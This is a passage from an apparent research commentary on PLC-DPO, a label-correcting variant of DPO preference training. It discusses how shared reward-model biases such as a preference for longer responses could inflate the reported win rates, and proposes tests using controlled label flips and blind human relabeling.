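They also compared the flip weights with a separate reward model's preferences on 8,000 pairs with no added flips. The reward model's preferences contradicted 23% of the labels, and the flip weight predicted these contradictions with an AUROC of 0.78, so the method is not merely repeating random errors from its own training. But the same reward model was the judge in the main experiments. If it shares a bias with the trained model, such as a bias towards longer responses, both the agreement and the win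 rates will be inflated. A smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge still favoured PLC-DPO over DPO, with win rates of 57% on AlpacaEval 2 and 61% on Vicuna.

Random flips cannot settle the question either, because they are unrelated to the model's biases. A more direct test would flip labels according to a visible feature, such as 30% of the labels that favour the shorter response. The developer could then see whether the corrections undo these flips or spread the same bias to correct labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

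A base model's likelihood margins stay fixed while another model is trained, so using them to reverse labels would add the base model's biases to the data once instead of amplifying them at each step. A developer using a self-correcting method can compare its reversals with these fixed margins and have people relabel a sample of the reversed pairs without seeing the existing labels. If the reversals mostly favour longer responses and the raters reject them, the developer should turn the correction off and return to the recorded labels.
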